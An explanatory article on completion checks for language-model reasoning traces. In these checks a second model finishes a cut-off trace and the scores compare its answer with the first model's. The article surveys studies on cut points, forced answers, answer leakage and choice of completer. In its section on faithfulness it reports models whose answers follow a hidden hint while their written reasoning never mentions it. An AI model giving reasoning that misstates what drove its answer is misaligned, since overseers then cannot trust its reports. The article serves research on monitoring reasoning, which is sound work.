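# Completion checks on model reasoning: testing whether a second model reaches the same conclusion from a partial reasoning trace

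## What a completion check on a reasoning trace is

A completion check tests the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers a question. The tester gives the first part of that reasoning to a second model and checks whether the second model reaches the same answer as the first. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the test only compares the two models' answers.

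A completion check tests a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step working that many language models produce between reading a question and stating an answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) splits each case into the query (everything the model receives), the trace and the answer. Traces vary greatly in length. Those collected in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) averaged four sentences. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared twelve models, one of which averaged 686 tokens per trace and another 5,716 (a token is a word or a piece of one).

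A checker has to rely mostly on the reasoning trace when there is no answer key, as with a clinical estimate worked out from a patient's notes or a proof of a new result. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a leading model's internal states, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out, but they can examine the steps of a trace if they have it. The actual trace is not always available. Roytburg and colleagues, for example, left proprietary models out of their comparison because the companies' interfaces return only summaries.

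They also cite oversight as a motive, because a weaker model can help supervise a stronger one only if it can find the gaps and errors in what the stronger model wrote.

### The procedure

1. Generate. The model under test, here called the generator, receives the question and writes a trace and an answer. The tester keeps both.
2. Cut. The tester keeps the trace up to some point and removes the rest, along with the answer. The part that remains is the prefix. The cut point, written t, is the fraction of the trace that remains, so t = 0.5 keeps half.
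3. Hand over. A second model, the completer, receives the question and the prefix, and nothing else from the generator.
4. Complete. The completer either reasons on from the prefix before answering (free continuation) or has to answer at once (a forced answer).
5. Compare. The tester sets the completer's answer beside the generator's. Over many completions, the share that match is the agreement.

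The last step compares the completer's answer with the generator's answer, whether or not the generator's answer is right. Much of the related research compares with the known correct answer instead. For example, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses the word "completer", for a model that finishes a maths solution several times from each intermediate step, and scores each step by whether those completions reach the correct answer.

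### A worked example

A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens. It throws away 15 faulty pens, sorts the rest into packs of 9, and sells every pack for €4. How much money does it take? Suppose the generator writes this trace:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. 96 − 15 = 81 good pens.
3. 81 ÷ 9 = 9 packs.
4. 9 × 4 = 36, so the shop takes €36.

The tester cuts the trace after step two (t = 0.5) and gives the completer the question and the first two lines. In one completion, 81 pens fill 9 packs, and 9 packs at €4 bring in €36, which matches the trace's answer. In another, 81 pens at €4 each bring in €324, which does not match. The prefix is sound, but the completer mistook the price of a pack for the price of a pen. A single mismatch can therefore reflect the completer as much as the trace, which is a reason to draw several completions. If eight out of ten end in €36, agreement is 80%.

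Suppose the generator makes an error in step two, writing 96 − 15 = 72, and goes on to get 8 packs and €32. A completer that continues from 72 without redoing the subtraction also gets €32, so the two models agree on a wrong answer. A completer that redoes the subtraction gets €36, and the mismatch reveals the error. The same prefix can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the completer redoes the subtraction.

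The example is also too easy to be a good test. Most current models would get €36 from the question alone, so a match after step two wouldn't show that the prefix led the second model to the answer.

### Four things a pass might be taken to show

Passing a completion check might show that a trace has one or more of at least four separate properties. A trace can have some of these without the others, so a pass does not show that its reasoning is good in general.

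Correctness, the simplest of the four properties, means that the generator's final answer is right. Whether it can fail while the other three hold depends on how strictly one defines a valid step. Suppose the generator misreads €4 as €5 and then calculates without error to €45. Each inference follows from the one before, but the answer is wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier class this kind of misreading as a failure of "groundedness", which they separate from validity. If the misreading counts as an invalid step instead, correctness cannot fail alone on a closed arithmetic problem, because copying the question accurately and calculating correctly guarantees the right answer.

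Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A trace can fail on validity alone when its errors cancel. For example, the generator writes 12 × 8 = 98, then 98 − 15 = 81, and still reaches the correct answer of €36 after two false statements. Correct answers with invalid traces are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which as many as 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems had invalid traces.

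A trace is sufficient if it contains enough for a reader to reach the conclusion. Sufficiency therefore depends on the reader, which in a completion check is the completer. A trace that correctly applies a specialist theorem is insufficient for a reader who doesn't know the theorem, even if the generator did rely on it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) measures a closely related property, "coverage", for a human reader with the same expertise as the person who asked the question.

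A trace is faithful if it reflects what caused the generator's answer. It would be unfaithful if, for example, the prompt contained a note giving the answer as €36, and the generator took the figure from the note, then wrote out the four correct steps without mentioning the note. The answer would be correct, the steps would be valid, and any reader could follow them, but the trace would misrepresent where the answer came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model's answer moves to match a misleading hint while its trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

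*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the steps causally affect the answer. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, that step was irrelevant.

The vocabulary is not settled, so the same term can mean different things in different papers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses "sufficiency" for the condition that the trace determines the answer, with no outside reader involved. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many authors use "faithfulness" for plain logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps.

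A pass is more direct evidence of sufficiency than of the other three properties, and only for the completer that was tested. Even that inference needs care, because a completer can pass in several ways. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave second models ten progressively longer prefixes of the same trace and found that the models could succeed by copying an answer already in the prefix, building on partial reasoning, or relying on their own competence. Copying is the most serious problem for the test. Roytburg and colleagues imagine a trace that consists only of the sentence "the answer is 5", which any completer can agree with even though it shows no work.

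A pass is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because models can also agree on wrong answers. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had a separate model remove the stated answers from whole traces, then gave the traces to other models. On a test of medical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and the increase included agreement on wrong answers. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) treat shared wrong answers as more informative than shared right ones. Models that both know the right answer will agree even without the trace, but two models are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so a shared mistake is good evidence that the trace led the second model to its conclusion.

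A completion check gives only indirect support for a trace's validity. The trace with the two cancelling errors would pass if cut after step two, because 81 is the right number to continue from. The check can't test faithfulness, because the generator isn't involved after it writes the trace, and the completer's output can't show what caused the generator's answer. Cheng and colleagues explicitly say that their transfer results are not evidence of faithful explanation.

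### Continuing one's own trace, and grading a finished one

Several established tests also cut a reasoning trace short, but they use only the model that wrote it. The *early answering* test from Lanham and colleagues makes the model answer immediately from a shortened version of its trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) lets the model continue reasoning from the cut and treats a return to its first answer as a sign of reliability. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) has the model continue from every intermediate point in its trace.

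A completion check tests the content of the written trace better when a second model continues it than when the generator does. The generator still has all the knowledge and habits that produced the trace, so it can fill in steps the text leaves out. A second model has only the question, the text and its own knowledge. Using a second model also introduces a new source of error, because it may be too weak to use a good prefix, or strong enough to reach the same conclusion without it.

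An arithmetic example in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) shows that the scoring also matters. The problem is to compute 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. One cut comes just after a step that gives 3x as 153,770, which is 100 too low. The model that wrote the trace then completes it ten times, and the score is the share of completions that reach the correct total, 335,306. A completion that builds on the error gets 335,206 and counts as a failure. A completion check would count it as a success if the original trace also ended at 335,206.

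In grading, a judge model reads the whole trace, including the answer, instead of a trace that has been cut short, and gives a verdict on it. As Aggarwal and colleagues write, a judge scores the text rather than acting on it. Under the grading prompt in *OPV* (2025), for instance, the judge returns the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if every step is correct. Lee and Hockenmaier list two other common formats, in which the judge gives a verdict on the trace as a whole or on one step in light of the steps before it.

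In the pen example, a competent judge would flag 12 × 8 = 98, which the completion check misses. The judge also sees steps three and four. The completer doesn't, so the check can reveal an error in those steps only through a different final answer, which doesn't show where the error happened. However, a judge can approve a step because it looks plausible, whereas a completer has to work out the missing steps itself and give an answer.

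### An assembled body of evidence

Completion checks have no standard protocol or agreed name. Lee and Hockenmaier describe the terminology of trace evaluation in general as highly unstandardised. The evidence comes from experiments that include some parts of a completion check.

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest match for the first four steps. It cut traces at three points and had other models finish them. On a set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems, Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT model solved 36% alone and 50% when it continued from the middle cut in traces by the larger Gemma-3-4B-IT, which itself solved 68%. These rates measure correct answers, not how often the small model reached the same answer as the larger one. The larger model was wrong on about a third of the problems, and matching its answer on those counts as incorrect.

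The scoring in Roytburg and colleagues comes closer, mostly as a side effect of how they selected problems. They kept only problems that all the generators had solved, so a correct completion also agrees with the generator. But this excludes every trace with a wrong answer, and those are the most important ones to catch. None of the experiments below combines a cut trace, a second model, and scoring by agreement with the generator whether its answer is right or wrong.

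| Experiment | Who finishes | Starting from | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A second model | Three cut points | Correct answers, plus a rating of the steps |
| Cheng and colleagues | A second model | Ten growing prefixes | Correct answers, plus agreement among the second models |
| Roytburg and colleagues | A weaker second model | Growing prefixes of correct traces | Correct answers |
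| Aggarwal and colleagues | A second model | The whole trace | Agreement with the generator |
| Pal and colleagues | Other models | The whole trace, stated answers removed | Agreement between models, and correct answers |
| Iwase and colleagues | The generator | A cut trace | Agreement with its own first answer |
| Lanham and colleagues | The generator, forced to answer | A cut after each sentence | Agreement with its own full-trace answer |
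| Wang and colleagues | A model trained as a completer | Each intermediate step | Correct answers |

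## Cutting the trace and asking for a completion

Before running a completion check, the tester decides where to cut the trace and what to ask the completer. Both decisions can greatly change the score for the same trace.

### Where to cut

The tester can cut the trace after a sentence or a step, which keeps every prefix readable. If the completer's answer changes between two neighbouring cuts, the tester can see which sentence or step came between them. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this with a model's own trace, forcing an answer after every step. Longer traces take more compute to test this way. Some models in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) routinely wrote 50 to 70 steps, so the study used 30 roughly evenly spaced cuts for any trace longer than 30 steps.

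Sentences vary in length, so the fifth sentence of one trace may come much later than the fifth sentence of another. Cutting at fixed fractions of the tokens makes traces comparable. Wang and Zhu (2026) cut at every tenth of the trace from 10% to 90% in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*. But a token cut can land in the middle of a number. In the pen example, a cut inside step two could leave "96 − 15 = 8", and the completer might continue as if there were 8 good pens instead of 81.

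Cheng and colleagues combined the two methods. They split each trace into sentences, then grouped the sentences into ten consecutive segments, each as close as possible to a tenth of the total tokens. If a trace had too few sentences, they cut it by tokens. This is a sensible default. The exact spacing seems to matter less, at least for comparing generators. When Roytburg and colleagues varied the width of their intervals from 2% to 20% of the trace, their ranking of twelve models hardly changed (the rank correlation stayed at 0.965 or above).

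A tester can also choose where to cut based on the trace's content. Lu and colleagues cut where the running total of the tokens' log-probabilities reaches 25%, 50% or 75% of its final value, so less predictable text counts for more. *Beyond the Last Answer* cuts where the trace moves from one line of thought to another.

It isn't clear that such rules are worth the trouble. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, compared three cutting rules on code generation and bug fixing. They stored 3,464 traces that four reasoning models had written for 866 Python tasks. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, then wrote a new solution from each shortened trace. The rules were:

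- Keep the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace.
- Keep at least the first third, then stop once the text becomes repetitive.
- Keep everything up to the first code that could serve as a final solution, plus a short buffer.

A new solution was scored on whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether or not the original had passed. As a control, the same completer wrote solutions from the full traces. This control matters because handing a trace to another model can change the result even when nothing is missing. On the two code-generation benchmarks, pass rates from full traces were within 0.6 percentage points of the original models' pass rates.

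Keeping half of each trace lowered scores by at most 3.1 points on those benchmarks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The repetition rule rarely applied and removed 2.2% to 6.4% of the text. The first-code rule removed 31% to 46%, and its effect ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.3, depending on the model and benchmark. Neither rule worked consistently better than cutting each trace at the halfway point.

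However, these results don't show that half a trace is sufficient. In separate runs with no trace, the same completer solved 71.1% of one code-generation benchmark and 68.1% of the other. With half a trace, it solved 74% to 79% of the first and 65% to 70% of the second. The traces added almost nothing on the second benchmark, so cutting them could make little difference there. The bug-fixing results are even weaker evidence, because the completer never solved more than 8.7% of the bugs.

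### Forced answer or free continuation

The tester can force an answer by closing the completer's reasoning section after the prefix, adding a cue such as "The final answer is", and allowing only a few more tokens. Leaving the reasoning section open allows a free continuation instead.

Free continuations and forced answers can give very different scores from the same prefix. Wang and Zhu had models continue their own traces and scored the answers for correctness. When Qwen3-32B was given only the first 10% of a trace, at least six of eight free continuations were correct on 70% of competition mathematics problems, while forced answers were correct on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight free continuations gave the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. On another problem, the forced answer was an intermediate value from the calculation. The gap between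 the two methods shrank to under 5 points once the prefix covered 70% of the trace.

Wang and Zhu explain the gap with an inequality, which holds for any answer *a*:

P_free(*a*) − P_forced(*a*) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced)

The left side is the difference between the probability that the model ends on *a* after continuing freely and the probability that it gives *a* when forced to answer. The right side is the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference over all sets of answers. A single answer is one such set, so the left side can't exceed the right. A large difference for *a* therefore means that forcing has changed which answers the model gives. This also holds when *a* is the generator's answer, as in a completion check.

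The wording of the cue can matter too. Across five cues, Wang and Zhu found gaps of 39 to 45 points when the cue opened a box for the answer and 56 to 94 points when it didn't. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found much less sensitivity: answers with and without the forcing text agreed on correctness in 85.7% of cases. But that comparison covers only cut traces that also produced an answer without the cue, which probably leaves out many of the early cuts where forcing does most harm. Late forcing can also lower accuracy. In *VERS* (2026), closing a model's reasoning once four forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with letting it continue.

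Cheng and colleagues tried both methods with second models. On problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, they looked for the first prefix from which each completer answered correctly. With forced answers, 94.5% of these first successes came after the prefix had stated the answer, whereas with free continuation, 88% came before it had. The early successes came about equally from prefixes that set out a method and prefixes that supplied intermediate results.

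On long calculations, a forced answer mostly tests whether the prefix already states the answer. A free continuation tests whether the prefix contains enough for this completer to finish, which is closer to what a completion check is for. This is less true when the completer can use knowledge from its training. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, 64% of first successes with forced answers came before the prefix stated the answer.

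In free continuation, a capable completer can ignore the prefix and solve the problem itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. It has a second model predict the final answer from a prefix, but lets the model reply "N/A" if the prefix doesn't determine the answer, which gives it less reason to work out its own.

### When part of a trace is worse than none

More of a trace does not always help. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each of four models used when unconstrained, then capped each model at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of its own number. They scored the models on correct answers and did not use a second model.

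DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of AIME problems with half its usual reasoning budget and 53% with no written reasoning. With 10% of its budget, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17%, compared with 67% when it wrote no reasoning. Grok 4.1 still solved 83% with 10% of its budget, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved none. The format of the reasoning also mattered. With 30% of its budget, Gemini solved 43% when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in prose comments.

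Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models. It may, but a capped model can also score lower simply because it runs out of tokens before it states an answer. A partial trace seems less likely to harm a completer that has room to finish. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally rose as the prefixes got longer. A tester can check for harm by also running the completer on the question with no prefix and seeing whether agreement is higher than with the partial trace.

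### Removing a middle step

A tester can also hide one step in the middle of a trace, instead of dropping the end, and ask the completer to restore it. This tests a chosen step directly, but the text after the gap may reveal what was there. If the tester hides step two of the pen example, the next line is still "81 ÷ 9 = 9 packs", which contains the missing 81.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Proof*, took this approach with proofs from recent mathematics papers rather than models' reasoning traces. They built 292 problems, each with one formula missing, and gave them to 17 models. A software agent chose which formulas to remove. Each had to be a complete expression that the proof needed, and a solver should not be able to recover it from the neighbouring lines, a standard template or the later text.

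How often the model restored a missing formula depended heavily on how the formula was selected. DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 29.0% of the chosen formulas but 74.4% of formulas picked at random. With reasoning switched on, it restored 49.2% of the chosen formulas and 74.0% of the random ones, so reasoning helped only on the chosen formulas. Many steps in a proof are routine algebra or bookkeeping that a model can fill in from surface patterns.

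To test for leakage from later text, Zhang and colleagues took a subset of problems and deleted everything after the gap except the next expression. One model's score barely changed (23.8% to 23.1%) and another's fell from 24.4% to 20.8%. These results are reassuring, but the expression right after the gap is often the most revealing one.

Scoring a reconstruction is harder than scoring a final answer because one formula can take many equivalent forms. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model compare each reconstruction with the original several times and took the majority verdict, which matched the consensus of two experts on 96.8% of 1,273 responses. The judge has to catch small differences, such as a wrong sign that invalidated one nearly identical reconstruction. It should also accept valid alternatives. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*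 (2026) gives an example in which two hidden steps can go in either order, so both orders are correct.

Dropping the end of the trace is the better default for a completion check because it leaves no text after the cut and tests the conclusion instead of a single step.

### Answer leakage

If the answer appears early in the trace, the completer can still copy it after the ending is cut. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then spend many more steps checking it.

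The simplest way to detect a leaked numerical answer is to search the prefix for it as a standalone number. Cheng and colleagues did this for AIME. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where exact matching is unreliable, they used a language model to look for leaks. They searched for the correct answer, but a completion check should search for the generator's answer, right or wrong, because a completer would copy that answer to produce a match.

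Searching for a number can produce false matches. If the answer to the pen problem were 9, the search would also find the pack size. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, counted single-digit answers to see how serious this problem was for their data. Single-digit answers occurred in 15% of a set of grade-school problems and in none of the AIME problems.

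Liu and colleagues also defined a measure of leakage called the gold-in-trace rate, where "gold" means the correct answer. At each cut point, it is the share of correctly answered problems whose prefix already contains the correct answer. They cut models' own traces in eleven languages, forced an answer at each cut, and averaged the results over the cuts. The adjusted score below multiplies accuracy by one minus the gold-in-trace rate at each cut before averaging, so it counts only correct answers that the prefix had not yet stated.

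| English problems | Model | Accuracy | Gold-in-trace rate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | R1-Qwen-32B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Grade school | Nemotron-32B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-32B | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| AIME | Nemotron-32B | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Nemotron-32B looks better on accuracy, but for most of its correct answers, the trace had already stated the answer, often within the first fifth of the steps. Adjusting for this reverses the ranking on both sets of problems. When the gold-in-trace rate is high, the model may have copied the answers or may have reached them anyway, and the score can't distinguish the two.

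The same calculation works for agreement. Suppose 80% of completions match the generator's answer at t = 0.5, and the prefix already contains that answer in three-quarters of those matches. Then only 20% of all completions match without an answer to copy.

There are several ways to control for leakage:

- Use only prefixes that end before the answer first appears. Roytburg and colleagues rescored their generators this way, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old ones.
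- Delete the stated answers and keep the rest, as Pal and colleagues did with whole traces.
- Plant a different answer and see whether the completer copies it. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a sentence announcing a wrong answer went into a model's own reasoning at 90 points where the model had been right. Answers forced straight afterwards repeated the planted one 64% of the time.

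A partial trace can give away the answer even when the answer itself has been deleted. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that the solutions to all 150 arithmetic puzzles it tested were predictable from a model's successful reasoning, even with the final expression absent. In the pen example, a prefix that ends at "9 packs" never mentions €36, but only one multiplication remains. No exact point separates prefixes that give away the answer from those that don't, because good reasoning should make its conclusion increasingly predictable. A match from an early prefix, with several steps left, is therefore more informative than a match near the end.

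### What access the check needs

The tester needs the generator's raw trace and a completer that can continue from a given prefix. Models with downloadable weights offer both, because the tester runs them and controls the whole input.

The full trace can be hard to get from commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the interfaces for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash provided only summaries. A completion check on a summary tests the summary, which may leave out steps or correct errors from the full trace. Access can change between releases, so a tester should check the provider's documentation for the exact model.

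The requirements for the completer are looser. Even if an interface doesn't let a tester write into the model's reasoning section, the tester can put the prefix in the prompt beside the question, as Huang and colleagues did. The completer may then treat the prefix as background and start again from the beginning.

### A sample prompt

This version asks for a free continuation and works with any model that accepts text:

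```
Below are a question and the first part of a worked solution.
The rest of the solution is missing.

Question:
{question}

Partial solution:
{prefix}

Continue from the point where the partial solution stops.
End with one line in this form:
FINAL ANSWER: <answer>
```

For a forced answer, replace the last three lines with:

```
Do not reason any further. On one line, give the answer that the
partial solution leads to, in this form:
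FINAL ANSWER: <answer>
If the partial solution does not settle the answer, write:
FINAL ANSWER: N/A
```

Neither version includes an instruction to check the earlier steps. Adding one would make the completer more likely to detect that 96 − 15 is not 72, but would also make the exercise more like grading.

### Set-up errors and their symptoms

Some faults in the set-up can be mistaken for findings about the trace. In *Same question, different history* (2026), one reasoning model used up its output limit so often that only about 23% of its answers were complete. Turning off its extended reasoning raised the share to about 95%. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes models that kept reasoning in the answer section after the trace was cut early, so the intended forced answer became a free continuation. Wang and Zhu corrected a fault in how their software read forced answers, which changed 90 results.

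| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The output limit is too low | Many empty or unfinished answers |
| The completer keeps reasoning after a forced-answer cue | Long answers, especially after early cuts |
| The cut falls inside a number or formula | The completer carries a stray digit or fragment forward |
| The prefix states the answer | Several completers switch to the generator's answer at the same cut |
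| The software misreads answers | Completions that match on reading count as mismatches |
| The prompt leaves out a definition or document that the generator had | Agreement stays low even with the full trace |
| The completer ignores the prefix | Completions restart the problem, and agreement barely changes with the cut point |

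## Choosing the second model

The second model can be too weak or too strong for a completion check. A weak model can fail to reach the conclusion even from sound reasoning, which makes the trace look worse than it is. A strong model can answer the question without the partial trace, or correct the trace's mistakes, so its answer is weak evidence about the trace.

The pen problem shows how this affects the score. The correct answer is €36, and the faulty trace ends at €32.

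| Prefix | What the completer does | Its answer | Agrees with the generator? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Mistakes the price of a pack for the price of a pen | €324 | No | No |
| Sound | Ignores the prefix and solves the problem itself | €36 | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty | Follows the error | €32 | Yes | No |
| Faulty | Repairs the error | €36 | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, a repair exposes the error when the tester counts agreement but hides it when the tester counts correct answers. Even when the tester counts agreement, a mismatch caused by a repair looks the same as one caused by a weak completer's mistake, so the tester needs to know in advance which the completer is likely to produce.

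### Measuring both kinds of mistake

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared completers' results with human judgements in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Four small models each finished every solution eight times from each step. A completer's estimate of where the solution went wrong was the first step from which none of its eight completions reached the correct answer.

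The completers placed the error too early mainly on problems they rarely solved on their own, where they could fail even from a correct step. They also sometimes placed it too late, which Ding and colleagues attribute to completions that repaired the error. The more capable Qwen model did this mostly on problems it usually solved alone.

In this experiment, the estimates were more accurate overall on problems that the completer usually solved alone, so a weak completer reduced accuracy more than a strong one did. The strongest available model still may not be the best choice for a completion check, because a model that nearly always solves the problem will agree with a correct generator whatever the prefix contains.

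To compare completers of different strengths, Ding and colleagues divide a completer's success rate from a step by its success rate on the question alone, and cap the result at 1. A completer that succeeds 30% of the time from a step and 60% of the time alone scores 0.5, as does a weaker one with rates of 10% and 20%. However, a completer that always repairs the error scores 1 with or without this correction.

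Sampling more completions can also help when the completer is weak. *GenPRM* (2025) varies the number of completions according to the completer's estimated success rate, because on hard problems its completer often missed the right answer even from a correct step. Extra completions only help if the completer succeeds occasionally.

### Differences between tasks

On some tasks, the choice of completer hardly matters. Cheng and colleagues gave traces generated by three models to four weaker ones, which solved between 16% and 46% of AIME problems on their own. With the complete traces, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the generators' accuracy on average. Complete traces are therefore useless for comparing completers, since even a very weak model can copy the answer.

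With shorter prefixes, results depended on the task. When Cheng and colleagues forced an answer on AIME problems, all four completers improved at almost the same rate as the prefix grew. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the completers' scores differed before they saw any of the trace and stayed in roughly the same order for most of it, so their own knowledge was affecting the score.

Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar contrast when they measured agreement. They gave whole traces to seven models with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count roughly indicates its size). On grade-school arithmetic, every completer agreed with the generators 96% to 98% of the time. On science questions, agreement ranged from 42% for Mistral-7B to 92% for three other models. The smallest and largest models both scored 89%, so size was a poor predictor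 of agreement.

Most experiments give a stronger model's trace to a weaker one, so there is much less evidence about equal or stronger completers. The main difficulty with equal or stronger completers is that they are likely to reach the same conclusion without the trace. A somewhat weaker model is a better starting point, provided it can finish the kind of reasoning in the traces.

### Completers from the same family

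A model family is a set of models from one developer, usually with similar designs and training. A completer from the generator's family might continue the trace more easily because it writes in a similar way. It might also make the same mistakes as the generator, which would make its agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Lu and colleagues, who found that a small Gemma model did better with a larger one's prefixes, paired generators with completers within and across two model families. The generators were Gemma-3-4B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, and the completers were Gemma-3-1B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) On the 5,000 competition problems, each completer finished every prefix once, and the prefixes were cut at 25%, 50% and 75% of the total log-probability.

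The table shows how often each combination answered correctly, not how often the two models agreed. The brackets show the change from the completer's own accuracy. Of the generators, Gemma-3-4B solved 68.1% alone and LLaMA-3.1-70B solved 60.8%.

| Generator | Cut | Gemma-3-1B (36.3% alone) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (47.8% alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 41.8% (+5.5) | 43.6% (−4.2) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 49.9% (+13.6) | 53.2% (+5.5) |
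| Gemma-3-4B | 75% | 55.3% (+19.0) | 63.8% (+16.0) |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 25% | 36.2% (−0.1) | 42.2% (−5.6) |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 50% | 38.5% (+2.2) | 46.3% (−1.5) |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 75% | 42.0% (+5.7) | 50.1% (+2.3) |

Lu and colleagues conclude that model family is decisive in whether a handover succeeds. They cite Gemma-3-1B, which solved only 36.2% of problems from the earliest LLaMA cut, compared with 60.8% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. But Gemma-3-1B solves 36.3% alone, so the prefix did not measurably reduce its accuracy.

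The evidence for a family effect is weak when each completer's gain is measured against its own accuracy. Gemma-3-1B gained more than LLaMA-3.1-8B at every cut, whichever model wrote the prefix. The completer from the same family as the prefix writer therefore gained more only when the prefixes came from Gemma.

Averaging the pairs gives a fairer comparison, because each generator and each completer then counts once in the same-family average and once in the cross-family average. Same-family pairs were 2.1 points more accurate than cross-family pairs at the 25% cut, 2.2 points more accurate at 50%, and 0.2 points less accurate at 75%. The choice of generator mattered far more. At the 75% cut, Gemma prefixes raised accuracy by an average of 17.5 points and LLaMA prefixes by 4.0. Even LLaMA-3.1-8B did better with Gemma prefixes than with LLaMA prefixes at all three cuts.

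Gemma-3-1B may have gained more because it had more room to improve. Lu and colleagues describe the two completers as comparable, citing published accuracies of 48.0% and 47.2%, but they measured 36.3% and 47.8% in their own runs.

They also rated the reasoning with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. The ratings changed much less than accuracy did. When Gemma-3-1B continued from the latest Gemma cut instead of working alone, its accuracy rose by 19 points, but its average rating rose only from 0.790 to 0.803.

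Anyone repeating the experiment should watch for several problems in the paper:

- The cutting rule, as printed, stops at the first token where the running log-probability is at least the threshold. Log-probabilities are negative or zero, so this will usually happen almost immediately. If the total is −40, the 25% threshold is −10, and a first token with a log-probability of −0.1 already exceeds it. The rule works only on absolute values, which the software presumably used, since the results vary with the cut.
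- The printed values for "normalized relative gain" do not follow from the formula. The formula subtracts the accuracy of the model that wrote the prefix from the accuracy of the combination, then divides by the prefix writer's accuracy. For Gemma-3-1B at the earliest Gemma cut, that gives −0.39, but the printed value is 0.37. Using the completer's own accuracy instead gives 0.15. Lu and colleagues cite these values in support of their claim about families.
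- The methods give a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes outputs vary between runs, but the limitations describe the continuations as deterministic.
- Lu and colleagues report no check for answer leakage, so copying could explain part of the gain at the 75% cut.

On this evidence, a tester loses little by choosing a completer from a different model family, and lowers the risk that both models make the same mistake.

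### Helping a model beyond its usual ability

A completer weaker than the generator will encounter problems it can't solve alone. If a good prefix never enabled it to solve them, every trace on those problems would fail the check, whether the reasoning was good or bad. Two papers seem to disagree about how much a prefix can help.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found that as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning raised a weaker model's accuracy on AIME problems, including some it had not solved before. They gave Qwen3-0.6B partial traces from Qwen3-32B and from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The traces from Qwen3-32B, which is in the same model family, seemed to help more, but those from GPT-OSS-20B also helped. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B improved when they continued partial solutions from the much larger Qwen3-235B.

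Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with what they call a guidability test. For each of ten models, they selected mathematics problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then placed the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace in the tested model's reasoning section and let the tested model continue. On the problems that all ten models had solved at most once, no model averaged more than 9.2% correct.

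Problem selection explains much of the difference. Bachmann and colleagues measured accuracy across a benchmark, which includes problems that the weaker model sometimes solves and may need only a little help with. The 9.2% figure comes from problems that all ten models failed to solve. When Li and Goyal instead used each model's own list of hard problems, average solve rates with guidance rose to between 19.7% and 35.0%. With guidance, each model still solved at least 98% of the problems it had solved in all eight attempts, so another model's writing did not in itself reduce accuracy much.

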